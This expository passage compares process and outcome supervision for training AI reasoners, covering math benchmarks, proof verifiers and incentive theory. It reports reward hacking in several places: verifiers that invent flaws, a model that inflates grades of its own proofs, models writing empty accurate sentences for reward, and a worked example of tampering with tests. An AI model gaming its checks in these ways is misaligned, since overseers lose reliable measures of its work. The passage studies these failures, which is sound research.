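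In a 2026 experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a judge that writes out its reasoning before it marks the steps of a solution. They rewarded it only for predicting whether the solution had succeeded. After training on 3,200 solutions, its score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A process reward model trained on the human step labels from OpenAI's study scored 56.5, though it was built on an older model.

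Having the judge write out its reasoning seems to matter. Fan and colleagues also trained a sister model on the same 3,200 solutions with three methods that use only outcome labels. Their own method scored 77.7, while AutoPSV scored 28.6 and the implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues scored 26.7. Neither of the other two methods has the judge reason in words.

The gain was much smaller on records of AI agents using tools and answering questions, where the judge found the first error 43.7% of the time before training and 49.1% after. Fan and colleagues' analysis predicts that the method will work less well when the steps only loosely determine the outcome, because a judge can then predict success without learning much about the steps.

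### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues had about 80 times as many step labels as the DeepMind group and used problems from mathematics competitions. A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one solution to each problem. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions.

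They also tested the reward models on exams released after the language model's original training data was collected, so it could not have memorized the questions. These included Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test American high-school students on college-level material, and the AMC, a mathematics competition. For each question, the reward models chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | ORM's choice | PRM's choice |
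|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM did worse than a simple majority vote on all three AP exams, so part of the nine-point gap between the two reward models reflects a weak ORM.

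Lightman and colleagues acknowledge two confounds in this comparison. First, the reward models were trained on different solutions. To get the most from their human labelers, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had wrong answers. Only 14% of the labeled solutions reached the right answer. The ORM was trained on a random sample about ten times as large. Second, the ORM's labels count a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so these bad labels may have hurt the ORM's performance, in addition to the lack of information about where the mistakes were.

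To separate these effects, they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, with the large PRM in place of human labelers. Each reward model learned from one of three kinds of label:

- whether the final answer was right
- whether the large PRM accepted every step, given as a single verdict on the solution
- which step, if any, was the first that the large PRM rejected

The second kind of label worked noticeably better than the first, which shows that lucky solutions do damage. The third worked best at every amount of data, so knowing where the mistake is helps too. Lightman and colleagues consider the second kind the more relevant version of outcome supervision, since lucky answers may be rarer in other fields. But that label requires someone or something to read the steps, so a developer can't get it from an answer key.

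This experiment may also explain the apparent conflict with the DeepMind study, which had fewer than 10,000 step labels. A small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

The large PRM made mistakes too. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The model solving the problem counted one favorable outcome for each color, or 5 out of 30, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him and can return either, so the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted the faulty step. Checking the final answer would have caught the error.

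### Is the alignment tax negative?

Making an AI system safer can make it less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision has a *negative* alignment tax, because it is safer and gets better results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the study, adds the qualification "at least in the math domain."

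There is good evidence for better results, but only in choosing among solutions. There is much less evidence for safety. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so they didn't measure trace error, and some of the 78.2% marked correct may contain wrong steps.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" argues that process supervision is safer because it rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, but no model in the study learned to write solutions from such a reward. OpenAI's announcement is misleading on this point because it says the company trained its model by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

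Uesato and colleagues trained models on both kinds of score. Training with a process reward model (PRM) and with an outcome reward model (ORM) gave almost the same final-answer error and almost the same trace error (last two rows of their table). In that experiment, the alignment tax of human step labels was about zero, excluding the cost of the labels. In separate work, OpenAI collected more than a million step labels and used about 800,000.

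### When the task is a proof

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof, so there is no number to check. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model made four attempts at every problem, and two experienced problem solvers graded each attempt out of seven points. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. In contests that ask only for numbers, however, leading models at the time did about as well as top human competitors.

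Some of the mistakes looked like habits learned from final-answer training. Developers often tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. On a problem that asked for all the integers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that they were the even numbers, but then reasoned that it should box only the number 2. Models also checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which is a good way to guess a number but doesn't prove the pattern.

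Petrov and colleagues attribute the models' boxing of answers to reinforcement learning on final answers. That is plausible, but they compared finished models rather than training methods, and these problems may also have been harder than those in contests with numerical answers.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, dealt with the second difficulty by checking the reasoning behind right answers to numerical problems from *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built on recent competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A correct proof accompanied 59.5% of o3's answers.

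So two models can answer equally well while one reasons much less carefully. The difference between them also suggests that a model can get answers right without a high trace error, though the companies' training methods may have differed in many ways.

Models soon got much better at writing proofs. In June 2026, mathematicians published results from the second round of First Proof, a test of research-level problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that six or seven of its proofs were "basically right," so the count depended on how complete a proof had to be.

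### Rewarding a whole proof

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on proofs by having a second model read each whole proof and give it a single score. They did this because a reward for the final answer can't teach a model to prove theorems. Their system blurs the usual distinction between process and outcome supervision, because the reward comes once, at the end, but a wrong step anywhere in the proof can lower it.

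They first had mathematicians score model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score. The verifier received more reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

This recreated the original problem in the verifier, which could correctly give a bad proof a score of 0, invent the flaw, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate.

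The proof-writing model then had to write a proof and assess it. Its reward was

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis)

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly scores it as 0 and explains the score well, but nothing if the model gives it full marks. A perfect proof earns 1 if the model scores it as perfect.

For the hardest problems, the trained model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

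These results show that judging whole proofs can work very well. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the reward, because Shao and colleagues didn't train the same model on final answers for comparison. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, which avoids the need for a verifier that might be wrong.

The method depends on how well models grade. When Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade the Olympiad solutions, one gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. A few months later, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged whether a proof was correct with 89.3% accuracy, close to the 90.4% rate at which human judges agreed with each other. GPT-5's task was easier, because it only had to accept or reject each proof.

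Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues compared were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. Similarly, before Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer to assess itself, it tended to call its work correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

Grading errors on weak proofs matter most for training. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader without supporting context overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points on a seven-point scale by an average of 1.7 points. If it graded good proofs accurately, the difference between a proof worth 1 and one worth 6 would shrink from 5 points to 3.3, and training would favor the better proof less strongly.

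*QEDBENCH* (2026) tested whether models favor proofs by other models from the same developer. After accounting for human grades and each grader's general strictness, it found that this favoritism was small compared with the overall inflation of grades. Petrov and colleagues had found a strong bias in o4-mini, which gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points, so favoritism may depend on the grader.

Giving a grader more help doesn't always make it more accurate. *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on training a small model to prove theorems, reports that adding a reference proof to the marking scheme made grading slightly worse. The paper tested this on two sets of proofs, one marked by humans and the other by another model, Gemini 3 Pro. The second set would not reveal mistakes that Gemini and the grader being tested shared.

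### Better answers with worse steps

This evidence leaves open how step rewards work in the kind of reinforcement learning that is now common. *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, from July 2026, tested them on a very small model, with half a billion weights, using the same grade-school problems as DeepMind. A program set the process reward by comparing the model's calculations with those in a reference solution. The outcome reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The paper also tested three mixtures of the two rewards.

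| Reward | Right answers (1,319 problems) | Valid reasoning (45 problems) | Average difference from the reference's number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Half and half | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
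| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |

Process rewards led to the highest number of correct answers, ten points ahead of outcome rewards. One likely reason is that a small model often gets all five of its attempts at a problem wrong, and then only the process reward differs between the attempts.

The paper's abstract describes the reasoning under process rewards as more valid, but in its results only 10 of the 45 solutions had valid reasoning with process rewards alone, compared with 18 for outcome rewards and 25 for the original model. The process-trained model wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. The program checked each calculation separately, so it could not penalize contradictions between them.

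These are single training runs, and eight solutions out of 45 could be due to chance. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that rewarding reasoning steps necessarily improves them. The DeepMind group's human readers judged whether each solution was correct up to a given step, while this program only checked for matching numbers.

Final-answer rewards may improve reasoning more than their critics think. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* cites a 2025 paper in which Wen and colleagues argue that these rewards implicitly encourage correct reasoning. This would be expected if sound steps lead to the right answer more often than unsound ones.

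The mixture with 90% process reward produced valid reasoning most often, in 27 of 45 cases, and nearly matched the best accuracy. Adding even a small reward for the answer may have discouraged the rambling. But both the process reward and the mixtures worked only on training problems that already had a correct step-by-step reference solution.

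## When no one can specify the right steps

A program can use a correct reference solution to identify the right steps. Most work has no such reference, and for some of it nobody could write one. In Eisenhardt's terms, such work has low task programmability.

Judging a step takes less knowledge than specifying it. A mathematician who could never have found a proof may still be able to check each line, so process supervision needs only a judge who can recognize a good step. A program can easily check the steps of a formal proof, but in open-ended research even experts may have to wait years to learn whether a step was good.

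### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, together with a program that checks them. The program accepts a proof only if every inference in it is valid, so checking the steps and checking the result are the same operation. A model rewarded only when Lean accepts its proof can't get the reward by reaching the right result through an error like "10 + 8 = 80".

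Lean can still accept unhelpful work. If the formal statement doesn't express what the mathematician meant, Lean will correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. A step can also be valid but useless, such as a true statement about prime numbers in the middle of a proof about triangles.

The larger difficulty is that people write most proofs in ordinary language. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) had a model translate whole solutions into Coq, another proof language, to check them for errors. This gave the right verdict for only 2% to 7% of solutions, far worse than guessing, presumably because so few translations passed Coq's checks. Translating one statement at a time into a simpler notation, then checking each with algebra software and a logic solver, gave the right verdict for 92% to 96%.

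Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, found a way to use Lean's verdicts without translating finished proofs. They gave models about 17,800 theorem statements. For each one, a model wrote a proof in numbered steps and paired every sentence of prose with Lean code for the same step. The researchers wanted to collect genuine mistakes, so they didn't show the model Lean's verdicts, which would have led it to repair them. Lean checked the code in order. Sentences before the first failure count as correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones count as incorrect.

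Code can fail even when the mathematics is right, so a second model read the error messages, tried once to fix faulty syntax, and judged whether any remaining failure was mathematical. After filtering, the researchers had 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 steps, all labeled without human annotators.

They then trained a small language model to verify proofs from the prose alone. For a proof containing an error, its reward was

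0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of incorrect steps rejected) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

In one six-step proof, step 5 contains an unjustified claim, so steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that rejected only step 6 would score 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.65, and one that accepted every step would score 0.

The verifier labeled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 new proofs before training and in 74.7% after. The same model reached 60.3% when it trained on the human step labels from OpenAI's study.

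The Lean labels contain many errors, though. Lean checks the code reliably, but a sentence can be mislabeled when the code beside it expresses it badly. Claude Opus 5 reread a sample of rejected steps without seeing the labels and judged most of those with formal faults, such as a badly applied Lean command, to be mathematically sound. The researchers therefore removed proofs that failed first at such a step. They kept the two largest categories of supposedly mathematical error, although Claude judged 13 of the 30 steps it reread in each to be sound.

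### Finding the first mistake in ordinary mathematics

Without a formal checker, a person or a model has to read the steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve models to test how well judges do this. A judge must identify the first wrong step or say that there is none. The test ignores later steps because it is debatable whether they count as correct. If a solution gives *x* as 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value.

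Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics also found the task hard. They hesitated over steps when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 67% of those to grade-school problems but only 48% of those to the hardest Olympiad-level problems.

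A correct final answer is also weaker evidence of correct steps when problems are harder. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest set. Step supervision could therefore help most on hard problems, where experts are least able to provide it.

A judge's score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so the score is low if either accuracy is low. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.3 passed 90.5% of the sound solutions but located the mistake in only 28.2% of the flawed ones, for a score of 43. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 across all the problems, and a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s automatic labels averaged 31.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, reached 87.9.

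Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested newer models on this benchmark and on harder ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses leading models' solutions to recent Olympiad problems, with no planted errors. IMO-GradingBench tests whether a model can tell if a whole proof is fully correct. The score on each of these two is the average of a model's accuracy on correct work and its accuracy on incorrect work, so guessing would score about 50. Answers in the wrong format count as errors, which can push a score lower.

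| Judge | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no extra training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Same model, human step labels | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Same model, Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

Human labels gave the best result for the small model on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble the ones OpenAI's labelers read. They helped little with whole Olympiad proofs, where the judge accepted about 79% although only 30% were correct. Lean labels had roughly the opposite effect. A judge may therefore need training on the kind of work it will supervise.

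Surprisingly, the newest models score no higher on ProcessBench than o1-mini did in 2024. The prompts differed, and the labels may also be part of the reason. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, so a model that applies a stricter standard would lose points for flagging other missing justifications.

Judges also make mistakes because they read too little. A solver may try an approach, see that it fails and turn back, and a judge that has read only as far as the failed attempt may mark it as the first error. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that a judge that couldn't see later steps put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases. Letting it read the rest of the solution cut this to 15.7%. But to score steps this way while the solver is still working, a developer first has to have it complete every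 candidate solution, which takes more computing.

### Agents and the steps they leave out

An agent that searches the web or keeps accounts can usually proceed in many acceptable ways. Bhat (2026) points out in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that a program can still check some of the agent's steps. It can check whether a tool call fits the tool's declared format and whether an ordering of tasks respects their dependencies. Bhat leaves out tasks such as summarizing, whose quality is a matter of judgment. Even where these checks apply, an agent can make a correctly formatted call to a tool it had no reason to use.

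Fan and colleagues trained judges on outcomes and found that they improved less at finding agents' errors than at finding errors in mathematics. They attribute the difference to how agents fail. A wrong answer in mathematics usually comes from a wrong line. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence, or kept exploring without making progress, and then no single step in the record is clearly wrong.

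Muse-Spark-1.1 failed the law-firm bookkeeping task in this way. It never opened the crucial document, so a judge who marked each action separately would have had nothing to mark for that step.

Fan and colleagues also explain the difference mathematically. They prove a minimum for how much the judge's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ *U* − *E* − *L*

*U* is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons, *E* is the uncertainty that corresponds to its error rate afterward, and *L* is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if every step had a correct label. All three are measured in bits, and an even chance of success or failure is one bit of uncertainty.

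Suppose the judge initially has no idea whether an attempt succeeded, so *U* is 1. After reasoning, the judge is wrong 11% of the time, so *E* is about 0.5. In mathematics, the step labels almost determine the outcome, so *L* is near 0 and the reasoning must contain at least about half a bit of information about the steps. If an agent's step labels leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, that minimum falls to zero.

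Results for agents also varied by task. One judge improved by 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, but got 3.2 points worse on HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

Some skill at checking mathematics carries over to checking agents' work. Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier only on mathematics, and it found the earliest error in 54% of the agent records in another benchmark. GPT-4.1, an older model, found it in 28% when simply prompted to do so.

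### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model to reason by rewarding right answers and a required format. The first version, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but had more conventional training, solved 39.2%. DeepSeek also tried PRMs and gives three reasons for abandoning them.

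General reasoning has no natural division into steps. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, some solutions had a break after every small remark and others ran several inferences together, so they had a model divide all the solutions again. In *ExpRL* (2026), models marked the start of each new step with three hash signs. After training with step rewards, one model had almost stopped using the marker, and many of its answers had one step or none. The paper attributes this mainly to a length-related penalty, since another model trained without it kept marking its steps.

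DeepSeek also found it hard to tell whether a step was correct. Labels from models might not be good enough, and people couldn't supply enough labels for large-scale training.

The third reason is gaming. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), for example, rewarding a model for each accurate sentence led it to write accurate sentences that added nothing. A developer can keep retraining the reward model, but this takes more computing and complicates training.

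*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests another reason, that step rewards might have prevented the model from learning to correct itself. This is plausible because judges often mistake a detour for an error, and a solver that loses reward for every failed attempt has less incentive to try an uncertain approach and abandon it if it fails.

DeepSeek describes its engineering experience with PRMs but gives no figures for the experiments, and it cautions that its failure doesn't show that the method can't work. It found PRMs good at choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs, but objected that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small relative to the extra computation.

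DeepSeek has since returned to judging the reasoning, at least for proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from later in 2025, scored each proof as a whole, so nobody had to define a step.

Other researchers still reward individual steps. In *RLAnything* (2026), a model uses screenshots and a summary of earlier actions to judge each action of an agent that operates a computer. The leading companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so it is unclear whether they do anything similar.

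### Research and shared values

DeepSeek's method needs problems whose answers a program can check. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, the company had people prepare examples for the model to imitate and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek warns that longer training against a learned reward model gives the system more chances to find shortcuts.

Open-ended research is harder to supervise than writing, because a reader can judge an essay right away. If an AI system proposes a new line of research on a disease, its developer is in the same position as Ouchi's laboratory managers, and his table predicts clan control in their case.

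The nearest equivalent in AI is training a model on stated values. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document that describes the character and priorities it wants them to have. The hope is that a model with good values will do careful and honest work even when nobody can evaluate it.

Ouchi's scientists, though, had learned their standards over many years, largely by working on problems that their teachers could assess. Clan control in the laboratory therefore depended on earlier supervision of both steps and results. A model's values also come from training on examples that someone or something could judge, and its developer relies on those values carrying over to work that no one can judge. In workplace simulations by Luo and colleagues, harmful supervisors and coworkers easily led models astray, which is a reason to doubt that the values will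 always carry over.

Evidence from the drug industry suggests that Ouchi may have given up on formal control too early. Laura Cardinal's *Technological Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2001), a study of 57 firms, found that behavior control, output control and input control were all associated with more radical innovation. Input control, which means selecting and training the right scientists, is the closest of the three to a clan. The study can't establish that the controls caused the innovation, since successful firms may have more money for managing research. But it is evidence against the idea that formal control and discovery are incompatible.

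One possible explanation is that research includes much work that people know how to do. Laboratory protocols are an example. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to check the steps of a biological protocol before anyone runs the experiment. It flags unsuitable actions, materials and settings, as well as steps that depend on earlier work the protocol omits. A step can differ from a published protocol and still be correct, since there may be several valid methods.

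The verifier caught 70% of the faulty steps and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the sound ones. However, the researchers had created the faults by altering sound protocols, and the verifier had trained on similar alterations, so it might miss more of the mistakes that scientists and models make on their own. It checks whether a procedure fits the experiment's aim, but not whether the experiment is worth doing.

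### Methods the supervisor doesn't understand

Even a competent judge of steps limits the system, because the system learns to work in ways the judge recognizes. Some evidence comes from training on human solutions, the most process-based method in Uesato and colleagues' study. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that such solutions can hold a model back because people often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them. A version of the model that DeepSeek trained on a small set of curated examples followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored lower on AIME 2024 (59.0% compared with 77.9%). DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the set, so this isn't a clean test of the argument. The final model, after more training, scored 79.8%.

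Supporters of process supervision reply that AI can help supervisors, as Stuhlmüller and Byun propose. A supervisor only needs to follow an explanation of why each step is reasonable, even if they couldn't have invented the method. Formal proof supports this reply best, since Lean will accept an approach that no mathematician has considered if every inference is valid.

In other work, the supervisor has to trust the assistant, and asking several assistants may not be much safer. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested three models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI on their 200 proofs, all four mislabeled the same 26. Some of the researchers' own labels for those 26 may be wrong, given how they were produced. But if most are right, a supervisor who consulted all four models about one of these proofs would have received four flawed assessments, and might have found any agreement among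 them reassuring.

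## How rewarded results are gamed

A supervisor who can't trust any judge of the steps can reward the result instead. Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* illustrates the risk with cases from politics, war, medicine, universities and orphanages in which organizations got the behavior they rewarded instead of what they wanted. Gibbons (2001) recounts in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that Kerr put much of the blame on managers' preference for simple, countable standards and their focus on the most visible parts of a job.

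The food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, so the managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to make earnings rise steadily. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized. The mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs, and Sears dropped the pay plan in 1992, after California officials prepared to close its repair shops across the state.

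Paying for results can work. Gibbons cites a car windshield installation firm that switched from salaries to payment per windshield. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new plan attracted faster workers. But few jobs are as narrow or as easy to check.

### When only part of the job is measured

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned Kerr's observation into a theory in which pay both encourages effort and shifts attention from one task to another. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

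For an agent who is indifferent to risk, as a model in training is, their formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task comes down to

best rate = *V*₁ − *V*₂ · *d*

*V*₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on the measured task, *V*₂ is the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an hour of drilling, which is measured, is worth $30 to a school, an hour of discussion, which is unmeasured, is worth $40, and each extra hour of drilling displaces half an hour of discussion. The school should pay $10 for an hour of drilling. If drilling displaced discussion hour for hour, the best rate would be minus $10, so the school should discourage drilling even though it is useful. If the two activities made each other easier, *d* would be negative and the school should pay more than $30.

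Sometimes the best contract has no incentive. Holmström and Milgrom describe a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful. They assume the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between care and speed. On a fixed fee, the contractor might spend four hours on care and four on speed, as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, means that an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends all the time on speed. If a careless job is worthless, the bonus makes the work worthless. This happens even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

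The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. A language model doesn't have to split a working day between tasks, and writing code that passes tests doesn't leave it too tired to write readable code, so this part of the theory applies only loosely. However, a bad measure can distort work even when the tasks don't compete.

### The cost of a distorted measure

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons gives a simple version in which the agent doesn't mind risk, so only distortion matters.

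The agent chooses how much of each of two actions to take, *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂). The list *f* gives the true value of one unit of each action, and *g* gives the amount that unit adds to the measure. The true value of the work is *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the measured result is *g*·*a* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. Effort costs the agent ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), so each extra unit of an action costs more than the last. The agent earns *b* for each unit of the measure, plus a fixed salary that affects only how the money is divided.

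One more unit of the first action earns the agent *b* · *g*₁ and costs *a*₁. The agent therefore stops where the two are equal, and does the same for the second action, which gives

*a* = *b* · *g*

The true value *f* never enters the agent's choice. The surplus, meaning true value minus the cost of effort, is then

surplus = *b* · (*f*·*g*) − ½ · *b*² · (*g*·*g*)

Raising *b* slightly changes the surplus by *f*·*g* − *b* · (*g*·*g*). The surplus is highest where this is zero, so

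best rate = (*f*·*g*) / (*g*·*g*)

Suppose a programmer can either write working code or tamper with the tests. Working code adds 1 to both the true value and the measure, while tampering adds 2 to the measure and nothing to the true value. Then *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 2), so *f*·*g* = 1, *g*·*g* = 5 and the best rate is 0.2.

| | Real work | Tampering | Measured result | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
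|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rate of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rate of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rate of 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Even the best rate yields only a fifth of the ideal surplus. A rate of 1, which would be right for a perfect measure, produces the highest measured result but is worse than not rewarding the programmer. The measured result is the same in the first two rows, so a manager who saw only that number couldn't tell an ideal programmer from one who mostly tampers.

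A performance measure is good if paying for it leads to valuable actions. Gibbons credits Baker with correcting the common belief that a good measure is one that closely tracks true value. For example, a company's earnings and stock price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but a manager paid on earnings can still neglect long-term investments that would raise the stock price. Similarly, a test suite that has reliably separated good programs from bad ones may stop doing so once an AI developer trains a model on it.

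### Lower rates and lighter training

A low rate of pay resembles a limit on how hard a developer optimizes a model. In Baker's model, an agent who maximizes *b* · (*g*·*a*) − ½(*a*·*a*) makes the same choice as one who maximizes

*g*·*a* − (*a*·*a*) / (2*b*)

If *a* = 0 stands for the model before reinforcement learning, *a*·*a* measures how far training has moved it, and 1/*b* sets the penalty for moving. A rate of 0.2 makes the penalty five times as strong as a rate of 1 does. Developers often penalize a model for drifting from its starting point, and they can also stop training early.

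The comparison is loose, though. All the harm in the example comes from the burden of the programmer's effort, while true value keeps rising with the rate. Changing a model's weights takes little besides computing, so the case for light training depends on gaming itself doing damage. If each unit of tampering destroyed half a unit of value, *f* would be (1, −0.5) and *f*·*g* would be zero, so the best rate would also be zero.

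Training also doesn't mix good work and gaming in fixed proportions the way Baker's agent does. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a trick earns nothing until the model happens to try it, but can then come to dominate its behavior. A developer can avoid this by stopping before that point, but not by using a small rate for long enough.

The developer also cannot always lower the rate by shrinking the reward. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, so multiplying every reward by 0.2 has no effect. The developer instead has to limit the rate with smaller or fewer updates, or with the penalty for drift.

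*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that stronger optimization can raise the measured reward while performance on the intended goal falls, and that optimizing too hard for one reward model's score can lower the score from a better reward model.

### Waiting times in the English health service

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied a large attempt to manage by results. From 2001, the government published a star rating for each organization in England's National Health Service, based on about 50 kinds of target. A few key targets, many of them for waiting times, mattered most, and managers who missed them risked public shame and their jobs.

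Reported waiting times fell. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. In 1999–2000, some ambulance services reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. After the 75% target became part of the ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

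Some of these figures were false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Some records showed many responses just under eight minutes and few just over. Auditors found that nine hospital organizations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. These changes resemble the tampering in Baker's model because they altered the figures without helping patients.

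Other hospitals met the targets by neglecting care that didn't count toward them, as Holmström and Milgrom predicted. Some canceled operations and brought in extra staff while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

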